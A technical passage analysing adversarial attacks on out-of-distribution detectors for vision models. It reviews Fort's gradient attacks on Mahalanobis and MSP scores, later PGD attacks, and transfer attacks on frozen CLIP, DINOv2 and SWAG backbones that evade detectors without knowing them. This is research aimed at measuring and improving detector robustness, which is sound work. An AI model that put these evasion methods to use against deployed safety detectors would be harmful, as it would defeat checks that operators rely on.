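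The same measurements raise doubt about one of the 2025 results. Zhao and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 8.9% for frozen DINOv2 with k-NN on two difficult collections, ImageNet-O and NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 30.6% on ImageNet-O and 29.3% on NINCO, even though they used a DINOv2 more than ten times as large and the best of 21 detectors. The setups differ in several details, but none obviously explains such a large gap, so the 8.9% needs independent confirmation.

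Models that link images to text did better on Fi-ImageNet-1k when given names of classes likely to be confused with the ID classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for twenty close relatives of each ImageNet class and flagged an image as OOD if it matched those names better than the ID names. With these and a general vocabulary added, the strongest model, SigLIP2-g, reached an FPR95 of 51.2%. When they supplied the true names of the 522 OOD classes, its FPR95 dropped to 6.0%. That version can't be deployed because it needs the OOD class names in advance, but it shows that SigLIP2-g's embeddings contain most of the information needed to separate these images. The scoring rule was the same both times, so the list of names limits detection, and producing a good list automatically remains an open problem.

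### Label errors in older OOD collections

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of OOD images that had been hiding among the ID data. The older benchmarks have the reverse fault: many of their "OOD" images show an object from an ImageNet-1k class. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but the benchmark counts it as an error. If a share $c$ of the OOD collection is really ID, the detector accepts a share $g$ of these mislabelled images, and its FPR95 on the true OOD images is $f$, then

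$$\text{measured FPR95} = (1-c)\,f + c\,g$$

Mislabelled images that look like ordinary ID images have $g$ = 95%, because the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. If one image in ten is mislabelled in this way, a detector with a true FPR95 of 10% appears to have an FPR95 of 18.5%. The AUROC of even a perfect detector could not exceed 95%, because the mislabelled images score higher than ID images only half the time. The penalty is greatest for detectors that best recognise ID objects, so mislabelling can change the ranking of detectors as well as their scores.

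In earlier work on NINCO, a collection of OOD images checked by hand, researchers drew 400 images from each of eleven popular OOD collections and removed every image with an ImageNet-1k object in it. This left 383 images from a collection of plants but only 151 from SSB easy, a set of ImageNet-21k images meant to be clearly different from the ID classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full and cleaned versions on EVA02-L, using the best detector for each. Cleaning lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. It fell from 40.2% to 15.1% on Species and from 30.0% to 7.3% on SSB easy. The cleaned samples are small, and images with no ImageNet object even in the background may also be easier on average, so wrong labels may not explain the whole drop. Still, much of the apparent weakness of good detectors on these collections was an artefact of the benchmark.

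The two kinds of label error therefore bias results in opposite directions. The older collections made detectors look worse than they were on ordinary OOD images, but they also contained few of the truly close cases, on which the same detectors fail most of the time.

### An average over unaltered images

All of these scores, whether good or bad, are averages over fixed collections of images. Their calculation uses the value of $S$ at each test image and nowhere else. Two detectors could give identical scores to every image in both collections, and hence have identical clean AUROCs, while one score stays nearly constant around each image and the other drops steeply as soon as a few pixels change. For an OOD→ID attack with budget $\varepsilon$, the relevant quantity is

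$$P\Big(\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} S(x_{\text{OOD}}+\delta) > S(x_{\text{ID}})\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ its largest change to any pixel value. The clean AUROC is the special case $\varepsilon = 0$. It is an upper limit on the attacked value but places no lower limit on it, and Fort's later attack on the same CIFAR task measured how far below that limit a fine-tuned ViT can fall.

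## A fine-tuned ViT on CIFAR-100 under direct attack

Attacks on OOD scores predate vision transformers. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, the 2018 paper that introduced the Mahalanobis detector, describes an attack on that detector in an appendix. The attack uses a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and generates meaningless images by minimising their Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class mean. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, then fooled several common detectors by slightly altering real images, both ID and OOD, with a perturbation budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

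These attacks did not show whether the much better embeddings of large pretrained transformers would also be harder to attack. In January 2022 Fort tested this by attacking the strongest near-OOD detectors of the time, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

### How the attack worked

The backbone was a pretrained ViT-L/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. It takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so the standard preprocessing first enlarges the 32 × 32 CIFAR images. In the main experiment, the attacker alters the enlarged image, which has 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 values.

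Fort took 128 test images from CIFAR-10 and tried to make them pass as in-distribution. He attacked each detector separately, taking 30 steps per image. At each step he computed the gradient of that detector's OOD score and moved every pixel value by 0.0003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowered the score. He did not alter the CIFAR-100 images.

After each step he recorded the score and the largest change to any pixel value so far. The steps did not produce a change of exactly 1/255, the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, so he interpolated between them to estimate each image's score at that size. He computed the attacked AUROC from these 128 estimates and the scores of clean CIFAR-100 test images.

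In one of Fort's examples, which uses smaller steps of 0.0001, the attack lowers the Mahalanobis distance of a CIFAR-10 airplane from about 2,800, near the most common value for CIFAR-10 images, to about 600. The most common value for CIFAR-100 images is about 1,000, so the altered airplane scores as more typical of CIFAR-100 than most real CIFAR-100 images do. The attack also works in the other direction, raising the distance of a CIFAR-100 crab from about 1,000 to 2,800. The crab is the only ID→OOD case in the paper, and all of Fort's attacked AUROCs come from OOD→ID attacks.

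### What remained of the separation

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC, ε = 1/255 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ViT-L/16, fine-tuned | 94.28% | 27.48% | 66.80 |
| Mahalanobis | ViT-L/16, fine-tuned | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56.65 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | ViT-L/16, fine-tuned | 97.11% | 71.84% | 25.27 |
| Similarity to class names | CLIP, zero-shot | 94.68% | under 10% | over 84 |

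The 41% figure can be read as the detector's accuracy on random pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one CIFAR-100 image. On clean images, the Mahalanobis detector correctly identifies the CIFAR-10 image as the outlier in 98% of pairs. When an attacker has altered the CIFAR-10 image, this falls to 41%. In the other 59%, the detector ranks the altered image as more typical of CIFAR-100 than the genuine CIFAR-100 image. Under attack, MSP is right in 27% of pairs and CLIP in fewer than 10%.

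Fort calls CLIP by far the least robust of the four techniques. This comparison is less informative than the others because the CLIP system differs from the rest in backbone, training and detector, and its score also uses the names of the OOD classes. The experiment shows that this system is fragile, but not which part of it causes the fragility.

### The detector's share: plain against relative Mahalanobis

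The first three rows of the table use the same backbone and budget, so the differences between them come from the detector. Replacing the plain Mahalanobis distance with the relative one lowers AUROC by 0.9 points on clean images but raises it by 30.5 points under attack, a gain that a comparison on clean data would not reveal.

The gap is too large to be an accident of which 128 images Fort picked. If the attacked AUROC is $A$ and the attacker alters $m$ images, the choice of images gives it a standard error of at most about

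$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{m}}$$

which is 4.4 points for $A$ = 41% and $m$ = 128. Put differently, each image accounts for 1/128 of the AUROC, or 0.78 points, and the gap equals the full weight of 39 images.

Why would subtracting a background term help against an attacker? Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, had introduced the relative distance for a different purpose. They split the plain distance into contributions from separate directions in the embedding space,

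$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

where $l_d$ is how far the embedding lies from the class mean along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the ID embeddings along it. In their experiment with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the OOD images were clearly farther away only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions added similar amounts to the scores of ID and OOD images and blurred the difference. Subtracting the background term reduced their contribution to almost nothing.

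There is an exact reason for this cancellation. The covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all ID embeddings together equals the shared within-class covariance $\Sigma$ plus the spread of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}(\mu_k-\mu_0)(\mu_k-\mu_0)^\top$$

With $K$ classes, the last term involves at most $K-1$ independent directions. As a result, $\mathrm{MD}_k - \mathrm{MD}_0$ depends on the embedding only through $K-1$ linear combinations of its coordinates. For CIFAR-100 and a ViT-Large, the plain distance depends on all 1,024 dimensions of the embedding and the relative distance on at most 99. An attacker can therefore make progress against the plain distance, but not the relative distance, by moving the embedding in directions unrelated to the classes.

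Fort's example scores suggest that a lot of this progress is possible. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a plain distance of about 2,800 and a relative distance of about 300, so its distance to the CIFAR-100 data as a whole must be roughly 2,500. A CIFAR-100 image has a plain distance of about 1,000, and its relative distance should be near zero. The CIFAR-10 image's plain distance is therefore about 1,800 larger, but roughly 1,500 of that difference does not affect the relative score. This extra distance helps identify unfamiliar images when they are clean, but an attacker may be able to remove it easily.

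This account is plausible but untested. A simple check would be to perturb images against the plain distance and score them with the relative distance, then do the reverse, but Fort reports neither. He says his result agrees with the greater stability that Ren and colleagues observed, but their paper uses "more robust" to mean that the score depends less on when training stops. In a genomics experiment with no attacker, the AUROC of the plain distance rose to 66% early in training and then dropped to 53%, while that of the relative distance levelled off.

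Clean results are also a poor guide to how much the relative distance helps under attack. Fort saw the 30-point advantage on a fine-tuned model, and fine-tuned models are where the relative distance looks least worthwhile on clean data. On a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues measured 94.42% for the plain distance and 93.09% for the relative one, and they suspected that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found a similar pattern with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. The relative distance lowered the mean FPR95 from 53.2% to 39.8% for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k alone, but raised it from 35.7% to 37.6% for one also fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

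### House numbers instead of airplanes

The advantage shrinks considerably on a far-OOD task. Fort repeated the attack with 128 images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-100 images:

| OOD images | Detector | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% | 25.27 |
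| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 99.40% | 34.47% | 64.93 |
| SVHN | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.19% | 43.22% | 53.97 |

The relative distance still does better, but by 8.8 points instead of 30.5. By the formula above, each of the two SVHN figures has a standard error of up to about 4.4 points, so the choice of images could account for most of this difference. Fort describes the benefit on this task as not prominent or absent.

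On clean data, SVHN's house numbers are easier to separate from CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10 images are, at least by the plain distance, but under attack they are surprisingly harder to separate. Fort takes this as weak evidence that far-OOD tasks may be more vulnerable in general. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of OOD collections and one backbone, but the relative distance's drop from 71.84% on CIFAR-10 to 43.22% on SVHN is well beyond sampling error. An operator who adopts the relative distance because of its near-OOD result cannot count on the same protection against other kinds of unfamiliar images.

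### Image resolution and the attacker's room to move

So far the attacker could change each pixel of the enlarged 384 × 384 image separately. Fort also ran the attack with perturbations confined to the original 32 × 32 pixels. The score under attack is then $S(\mathrm{resize}(x))$, and the attacker backpropagates through the resizing step to get the gradient for the small image $x$.

The model, the detector and the budget of 1/255 stay the same, but the results look very different. The table also includes a second ViT-L/16, with an input size of 224 × 224, which Fort used in his ensemble experiments.

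| Pixels the attacker may change | Input size of the model | Images attacked | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 × 384 | 384 × 384 | 128 | 41.33% | 71.84% |
| 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 128 | 56.14% | 69.82% |
| 32 × 32 | 384 × 384 | 32 | 93.11% | 90.13% |

The plain distance loses 57 points when the attacker controls the enlarged image but only 5 when the attacker controls the original, because the original has far fewer values to change. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and the enlarged image has 144 times as many. Changing one original pixel brightens or darkens a patch of roughly 12 × 12 enlarged pixels together.

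For a small budget, the size of this effect follows from the gradient. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the score with respect to the $i$-th value of the enlarged image. If the attacker can set each value separately, the score falls by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

If enlargement gives the $j$-th original value a weight $R_{ij}$ in the $i$-th enlarged one, an attacker restricted to the original image achieves only

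$$\varepsilon\sum_j\Big|\sum_i R_{ij}\,g_i\Big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

The inequality holds whenever each enlarged value is a weighted average of original ones, as in bilinear enlargement. Suppose that within one patch, brightening half of the pixels would lower the score and brightening the other half would raise it. An attacker who can change the enlarged image brightens the first half and darkens the second, so every change lowers the score. An attacker who can change only the original must brighten or darken the whole patch, so the two effects cancel. The large drop at 384 × 384 indicates that the ViT's score depends heavily on fine patterns of this kind, which no 32 × 32 image can contain.

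The ranking of the two detectors changes with resolution. The relative distance leads by 30.5 points at 384 × 384 and by 13.7 at 224 × 224, but trails by 3.0 at 32 × 32. Fort writes that the benefit of the relative distance, or at least comparable performance, "persists" at low resolution, although his table shows the plain distance ahead. The reversal is weak evidence because the 32 × 32 run used only 32 images. A single image accounts for 3.1 points, more than the whole difference, and the plain distance already led by 0.9 points before the attack. The two detectors seem to perform about equally when the attacker has few pixels to change. The narrower gap at 224 × 224 is better supported, but that model differs from the 384 × 384 one in its fine-tuning as well as its input size.

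Which row applies to a real system depends on the resolution at which the attacker can change the image. An attacker who submits a 32 × 32 file controls 3,072 numbers, and the fine-tuned ViT resisted such attacks well at this budget. But 32 × 32 images are rare outside research collections. A camera or an upload form normally delivers photographs with at least as many pixels as the model takes in, which gives the attacker as much freedom as in the first row. Fort concludes that lower resolution makes detection more robust. Using this as a defence would mean shrinking every incoming photograph, which discards detail that may be needed to recognise it. CIFAR images lack that detail to begin with, so the experiment does not measure the effect of losing it.

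### Two models instead of one

Averaging the OOD scores of several models was already used to improve clean detection. Fort tested whether it also helps against an attacker, using the ViT-L/16 and a hybrid, R50+ViT-L/32, which puts a ResNet-50 in front of the transformer. Both models were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 at an input size of 224 × 224. The attacker knows both models and directly lowers their average score.

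| Model | Detector | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Mahalanobis | 97.72% | 56.14% | 41.58 |
| R50+ViT-L/32 | Mahalanobis | 96.95% | 54.94% | 42.01 |
| Both, averaged | Mahalanobis | 97.91% | 68.67% | 29.24 |
| ViT-L/16 | Relative Mahalanobis | 96.92% | 69.82% | 27.10 |
| R50+ViT-L/32 | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.09% | 68.53% | 28.56 |
| Both, averaged | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.69% | 78.64% | 19.05 |

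The last figure differs from the one in print. Fort's table gives a loss of 9.05 points for the ensemble with the relative distance, but 97.69 minus 78.64 is 19.05. The other five losses in his table are correct, so this is most likely a dropped digit. If the printed value were right, adding the second model would remove two thirds of the ViT-L/16's loss. It actually removes 30%, as it does with the plain distance.

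An ensemble helps because one perturbation has to work on two models. Changing a pixel can lower both scores if their gradients have the same sign there, but if the signs are opposite, lowering one score raises the other and the average falls less. The benefit therefore depends on how different the models are. These two share a transformer design and training data, so a more varied pair might do better, but Fort tried only this pair.

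As a rough comparison, the table shows that the choice of detector affects the attacked AUROC much more than the choice between these two closely related backbones. Switching from the plain distance to the relative one changes the AUROC by almost 14 points on either backbone, compared with little more than one point for switching from the ViT-L/16 to the hybrid with either distance.

Fort suggests combining an ensemble with the relative distance as an easy fix that takes little computation, although the ensemble doubles the computation for every image. He adds that safety-critical uses will probably need something stronger. Even with both measures, the detector misranks 21 of 100 pairs under attack, compared with about two on clean images.

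### How strong the attack was

All of these attacked AUROCs are upper bounds, and several features of the design suggest that a better search could have lowered them further.

The most important difference from PGD is that Fort's search has no projection to keep the perturbation at 1/255, so the score that counts comes from the step where the perturbation reaches that size. Each step changes a pixel value by at most 0.0003, so no value can reach 1/255, or about 0.0039, before the fourteenth step. The perturbation reaches that size on exactly the fourteenth step as long as at least one of the 442,368 values moves in the same direction every time. Many other values will have changed direction along the way and moved by less than the 1/255 allowed. PGD would keep running and improve these values further.

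Fort says he chose the step size of 0.0003 arbitrarily, and he kept it constant throughout each search. He started each search from the unaltered image and did not restart from random points nearby, a common way to escape a poor starting position. He also gives no evidence that the scores had stopped falling at a given budget.

These weaknesses hardly matter for the main finding, since a short, simple search already pushes the plain Mahalanobis distance below chance and a better one could only make the detector look worse. They matter a great deal for the comparisons between detectors. The relative distance's 71.84% could mean that no perturbation of this size does much more harm, or that the relative distance is slower to attack and the search makes less progress in fourteen steps. The same doubt applies to the ensembles, whose combined score is harder to optimise. If the gap stayed as wide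 after several hundred steps within a fixed budget, that would settle the matter in favour of the first explanation.

The attack left the ID images unchanged, so the tables also don't measure how often an attacker could get a valid CIFAR-100 image rejected.

### Later attacks on the relative distance

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) presents the relative distance as a solution to the weaknesses Fort found and as a detector that is robust to adversarial perturbations. This goes beyond what Fort showed. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of his 1/255 experiment with a stronger attack on the relative distance.

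The closest thing to one came out in September 2022. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested both distances on a ViT with a budget of 8/255, which they argue still leaves the content of a CIFAR image unchanged. They used PGD with ten steps, a random starting point and a proper projection. They also attacked the ID images, first alone and then together with the OOD images. The AUROCs are means over eight OOD collections, including handwritten digits, birds, flowers and scenes:

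| ID data | Detector | Clean | OOD images attacked | ID images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 87.9% | 12.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 27.9% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relative Mahalanobis | 91.5% | 36.1% | 36.5% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 97.5% | 17.2% | 44.8% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
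| CIFAR-10 | Relative Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 44.6% | 42.7% | 2.5% |

Every attacked value is below 50%, so the relative distance offers no usable protection at this budget. Under OOD→ID attacks with CIFAR-100 as ID, it leads the plain distance by 8.2 points, close to the 8.8 that Fort measured on SVHN. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the plain distance leads by 4.9 points. Most of the eight datasets differ from CIFAR in style, so these results fit the impression from SVHN that the relative distance has a large advantage only on near-OOD images.

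The two distances differ most clearly in the ID→OOD column, which has no counterpart in Fort's tables. Attacks on CIFAR-100 images reduce the AUROC of the plain distance to 5.3% and that of the relative distance to 36.5%. One would expect this gap if the relative distance ignores most directions in the embedding space. To get a valid image rejected, an attacker can raise its plain distance by pushing its embedding away from the ID data in any direction. The relative distance rises only if the embedding moves away from its class in one of the few directions that separate classes.

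These results still come from a fairly weak attack. Each of its ten steps is 2/255, twice Fort's whole budget, so the search is coarse. *RODEO* (2025) uses a more thorough attack, with 1,000 steps, ten random restarts, a budget of 8/255 and perturbations on both ID and OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as ID, this attack lowers the AUROC of a ViT with MSP from 95.1% to 0.0%, meaning that practically every attacked OOD image scores as more in-distribution than every attacked ID image. *RODEO* does not test the relative distance.

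*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tests the plain Mahalanobis distance against a different kind of attack, in which large, visible perturbations make an image unrecognisable to people while the classifier keeps its original label. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged all such images when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker added the Mahalanobis distance to its objective with a weight of 0.001, the detector flagged none, and the classifier still gave every image its original label. On a small ViT trained from scratch, the detector caught only 43–50% of the images even when the attacker ignored it, and the same small weight was enough to evade it.

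The 2018 paper on the Mahalanobis detector suggested that there is some protection against such attackers because they need the class means and covariance matrix, and therefore information about the training data. Borji tested how much protection this gives by fitting a second detector on data the attacker had not used. The images evaded it as completely as the first.

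## Frozen CLIP, DINOv2 and SWAG models attacked without knowledge of the detector

Fort's attacker had the fine-tuned model's weights and lowered the exact score that the detector used. In July 2023, Inkawhich and colleagues tested an attacker who knew only that the target system probably ran on a popular public backbone with frozen weights. This attacker computed perturbations from the backbone's embeddings alone and sent the perturbed images to systems without knowing their classes, classifier or detector.

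The approach works because an operator building on a frozen backbone adds only a list of class names or a simple classifier, plus an OOD score and its threshold. These all depend on the embedding, so moving it far enough disturbs them all. The backbone is often easy to guess. In June 2023, most of the popular zero-shot classifiers on the model-sharing site HuggingFace came from OpenAI and LAION.

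Later work makes similar assumptions. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes an attacker who can download the encoder but has no access to the downstream task. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) call the widely reused frozen backbone a "single point of failure".

### Pushing an embedding away from where it started

For the ID→OOD attack, the attacker takes an ID image $x$ and searches for the perturbation that makes its embedding least similar to the original one:

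$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

Inkawhich and colleagues call this "Away From Start". The formula does not use a class, training image or detector, and it applies to any network that produces an embedding.

A little geometry shows why this harms a detector that compares embeddings with ID data. Write $\angle(a,b)$ for the angle between two embeddings. For any stored ID embedding $n$,

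$$\angle\big(f(x+\delta),n\big)\;\ge\;\angle\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)-\angle\big(f(x),n\big)$$

Suppose the nearest stored image to a clean cat photograph is 37° away, a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the attack turns the cat's embedding by 90°, that stored image is at least 53° away, a similarity of at most 0.6. Any other stored images that were close to the cat also end up far from it. But the inequality doesn't limit how close the embedding can come to images of a different class. In the system for airplanes, trains, dogs and cats, the altered cat's embedding may land far from every stored image, where the detector rejects it, or among the dogs, where the system accepts it as a dog.

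The search takes 20 PGD steps with a budget of 16/255. The similarity starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the search needs some randomness to start. Randomly resizing the image in about half of the steps can provide it. Resizing also makes the perturbation depend less on the particular surrogate, the model on which the attacker computes it. Momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, also reduces this dependence.

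### What the paper's AUROC compares

An attacked AUROC normally compares ID images with OOD images. Inkawhich and colleagues leave OOD images out of this calculation and compare attacked ID images with clean ones:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(S(x'_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

An attack with no effect gives 50%. At 100%, the detector scores every attacked image as less familiar than every clean one. A high value therefore means that the attack succeeded, whereas in Fort's tables it means that the detector resisted the attack.

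They also report the share of attacked ID images that the detector rejects, using a threshold that rejects 5% of clean ID images. Their accuracy figure is the share of attacked images that are still classified correctly, whether or not the detector accepts them.

### Zero-shot CLIP on OxfordPets

The main experiments used eight CLIP models: six ViTs and two ConvNeXts, which are modern convolutional networks. Each model classified images zero-shot, with MCM as the detector. One of the four tasks, OxfordPets, consists of photographs of cat and dog breeds. On its clean images, the models were 85.9% to 94.1% accurate, and MCM separated the pets from photographs of plants, scenes and textures with AUROCs of at least 98.2%.

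At 16/255 very little of this remained. The transfer columns are averages over the CLIP models that the attacker did not use:

| Surrogate | Accuracy, white-box | AUROC, white-box | Rejected, white-box | Accuracy, transfer | AUROC, transfer | Rejected, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 1.7% | 96.3% | 85.0% | 49.9% | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 1.2% | 95.1% | 76.8% | 46.1% | 93.9% | 71.3% |
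| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 7.0% | 98.6% | 93.5% | 57.6% | 89.1% | 53.3% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 1.0% | 93.5% | 69.3% | 31.6% | 96.9% | 84.2% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.5% | 98.9% | 96.5% | 19.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 16.4% | 97.9% | 89.8% |
| LAION B/32 + H/14 | – | – | – | 7.9% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| LAION B/32 + H/14 + DINOv2 B/14 | – | – | – | 4.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

Random noise of the same strength did little harm, so the damage comes from the direction of the perturbation.

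How well the attack transfers depends heavily on the surrogate model. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that LAION's ViT-H/14 transfers best because of its size, but size cannot be the main reason. The ViT-L/14 models from OpenAI and LAION are equally large, yet perturbations computed on LAION's lower accuracy on other models to 19.4%, compared with 57.6% for OpenAI's. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is also a worse surrogate than its two smaller models. Five of the eight targets are LAION models, but this is not the only reason for LAION's advantage, because its ViT-L/14 also lowers the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 25.5%, while OpenAI's own ViT-L/14 lowers it only to 59.6%. The difference must come from something in the training, but the experiment does not isolate it.

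The attacks also transfer across architectures. The larger ConvNeXt has a clean accuracy of 94.1%, which drops to 26.8% under attack when the only surrogate is ViT-H/14. Adding ViT-B/32 to the surrogates lowers it to 19.7%, and adding a DINOv2 model lowers it to 7.7%. The DINOv2 model strengthened the attack on CLIP even though it was trained without text.

A budget of 16/255 is large, 16 times the one at which Fort measured his detectors. Inkawhich and colleagues also tried smaller budgets with the two LAION surrogates and describe the effect at 8/255 as still devastating for all three targets they tested, though they show these results only as curves. A white-box attack needs about half the budget of a transfer attack to do the same damage. A two-dimensional projection of CLIP embeddings from a different task, which uses 20 ImageNet classes, is consistent with this. At 4/255, the attacked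 images still lie among the clean ones. White-box perturbations separate them completely at 8/255, and transferred ones at 16/255. Once separated, the attacked images form a single cluster in which the classes may no longer be distinguishable.

The tasks are also small, with at most 101 classes, in a collection of food photographs. On a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the three-model ensemble attack caused the detector to reject 68.1% of images, far fewer than on OxfordPets. MCM gives clean images lower confidence scores when there are more classes, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts more attacked images. The lower rejection rate doesn't make the larger task safer, because accuracy under the same attack was only 10.4% and many wrongly labelled images therefore passed the detector.

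### Counting the wrong answers that the system accepts

Rejection rates alone can make a vulnerable system look robust, as the DINOv2 experiments show most clearly. The target was a frozen DINOv2 ViT-L/14, again on OxfordPets at 16/255, with two classifiers that both used MSP as the OOD score. One was a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings. The other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which chooses a label by a vote over the labels of the nearest stored images.

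With DINOv2 ViT-B/14 as the surrogate, the linear probe labelled 3.2% of the attacked images correctly and nearest neighbour 3.7%. The detector rejected 92.7% of the attacked images with the linear probe and 57.8% with nearest neighbour. The AUROC, where higher is better for the attacker, was 98.7% for the linear probe and 87.2% for nearest neighbour. Nearest neighbour looks considerably more robust by both detection measures.

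But the images that the detector fails to reject still get a label. Let $R$ be the share of attacked images rejected, $C$ the share labelled correctly, and $W$ the share accepted with a wrong label. The paper doesn't report $W$, but the other two shares confine it to a range:

$$\max(0,\;1-R-C)\;\le\;W\;\le\;\min(1-R,\;1-C)$$

The lower limit assumes that every correctly labelled image is among the accepted ones. For the linear probe it is 100 − 92.7 − 3.2 = 4.1%, and for nearest neighbour it is 100 − 57.8 − 3.7 = 38.5%. The last column of this table gives the full range:

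| Surrogate | Classifier on DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | AUROC | Correct label | Rejected | Accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 B/14 | Linear probe | 98.7% | 3.2% | 92.7% | 4.1–7.3% |
| DINOv2 B/14 | Nearest neighbour | 87.2% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 38.5–42.2% |
| CLIP B/32 + H/14 | Linear probe | 95.8% | 38.1% | 79.2% | 0–20.8% |
| CLIP B/32 + H/14 | Nearest neighbour | 72.3% | 41.0% | 47.8% | 11.2–52.2% |
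| SWAG B/16 | Linear probe | 88.0% | 70.3% | 45.9% | 0–29.7% |
| SWAG B/16 | Nearest neighbour | 46.2% | 71.7% | 14.4% | 13.9–28.3% |
| Both CLIPs + DINOv2 B/14 | Linear probe | 99.2% | 2.5% | 95.5% | 2.0–4.5% |
| Both CLIPs + DINOv2 B/14 | Nearest neighbour | 89.6% | 2.5% | 65.5% | 32.0–34.5% |

Neither system withstands the attack computed on DINOv2. The linear-probe system accepts and correctly labels at most 3.2% of the images, and the nearest-neighbour system at most 3.7%. The linear-probe system fails mostly by discarding valid images, while the nearest-neighbour system discards fewer but confidently mislabels about two in five.

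Whether a rejection or a wrong label is worse depends on the application. Compared with nearest neighbour, the linear probe causes 34.9 percentage points more rejections and at least 31.2 points fewer accepted wrong labels. It is therefore the better choice whenever a wrong label does more than about 1.12 times as much harm as a rejection. Wrong labels might be more acceptable than gaps in a photo album, but rejections are usually preferable in a system that acts on the label or passes rejected images to a person. Nearest neighbour scores better on AUROC and rejection rate regardless of the application, because neither metric takes the label into account. A test of ID→OOD attacks should therefore also count the attacked images that the system accepts with a wrong label.

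Other results also look less robust when accepted wrong answers are counted. When the attacker has the weights of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on the task with 100 ImageNet classes, the detector rejects 50.4% of attacked images. Only 0.4% of attacked images get the right label, so the detector accepts at least 49.2% with a wrong label.

The nearest-neighbour detector does poorly here partly because its score is the share of votes for the winning class, not the distance to the nearest stored images. An embedding far from all ID data still has nearest neighbours, and if they happen to agree, the detector assigns it full confidence, whereas the $k$-NN distance would rise. MSP and MCM have a related weakness because they measure how clearly one class beats the others, not how well any class fits. Inkawhich and colleagues tested no distance-based score, so we can't tell from their results how the Mahalanobis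 or $k$-NN detector would have done.

They did look at where attacked CLIP embeddings end up, using a tool that finds text matching an embedding. In most cases the subject stayed roughly the same, but the texture described changed or the description became vaguer. The tool described an attacked hamburger as a fractal and a sailboat as a painting. In a few cases the subject changed completely, with a red salamander becoming a "painting of a cat" and a train becoming luggage. An embedding that matches "painting" or "fractal" fits none of the classes well, so a detector is more likely to reject it, but the salamander's would probably pass as a cat if cats are among the system's classes.

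### Transfer between CLIP, DINOv2 and SWAG

SWAG learns from weak labels, the hashtags that people attach to their pictures, so its training differs from CLIP's and DINOv2's. According to Inkawhich and colleagues, no one had previously shown that a perturbation computed on one of these three kinds of backbone works on another.

Adversarial perturbations transfer between these models, but unevenly. Perturbations from the two CLIP models lower the linear probe's accuracy to 38.1% on DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and to 11.0% on a SWAG ViT-L/16. Those from DINOv2 ViT-B/14 lower it to 14.7% on SWAG, while those from SWAG ViT-B/16 lower it only to 70.3% on DINOv2. DINOv2 was therefore harder to attack with perturbations from other model families. Perturbations from the smaller DINOv2 ViT-B/14 worked well against it, which is unsurprising, since Oquab and colleagues distilled both models from the same large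 model.

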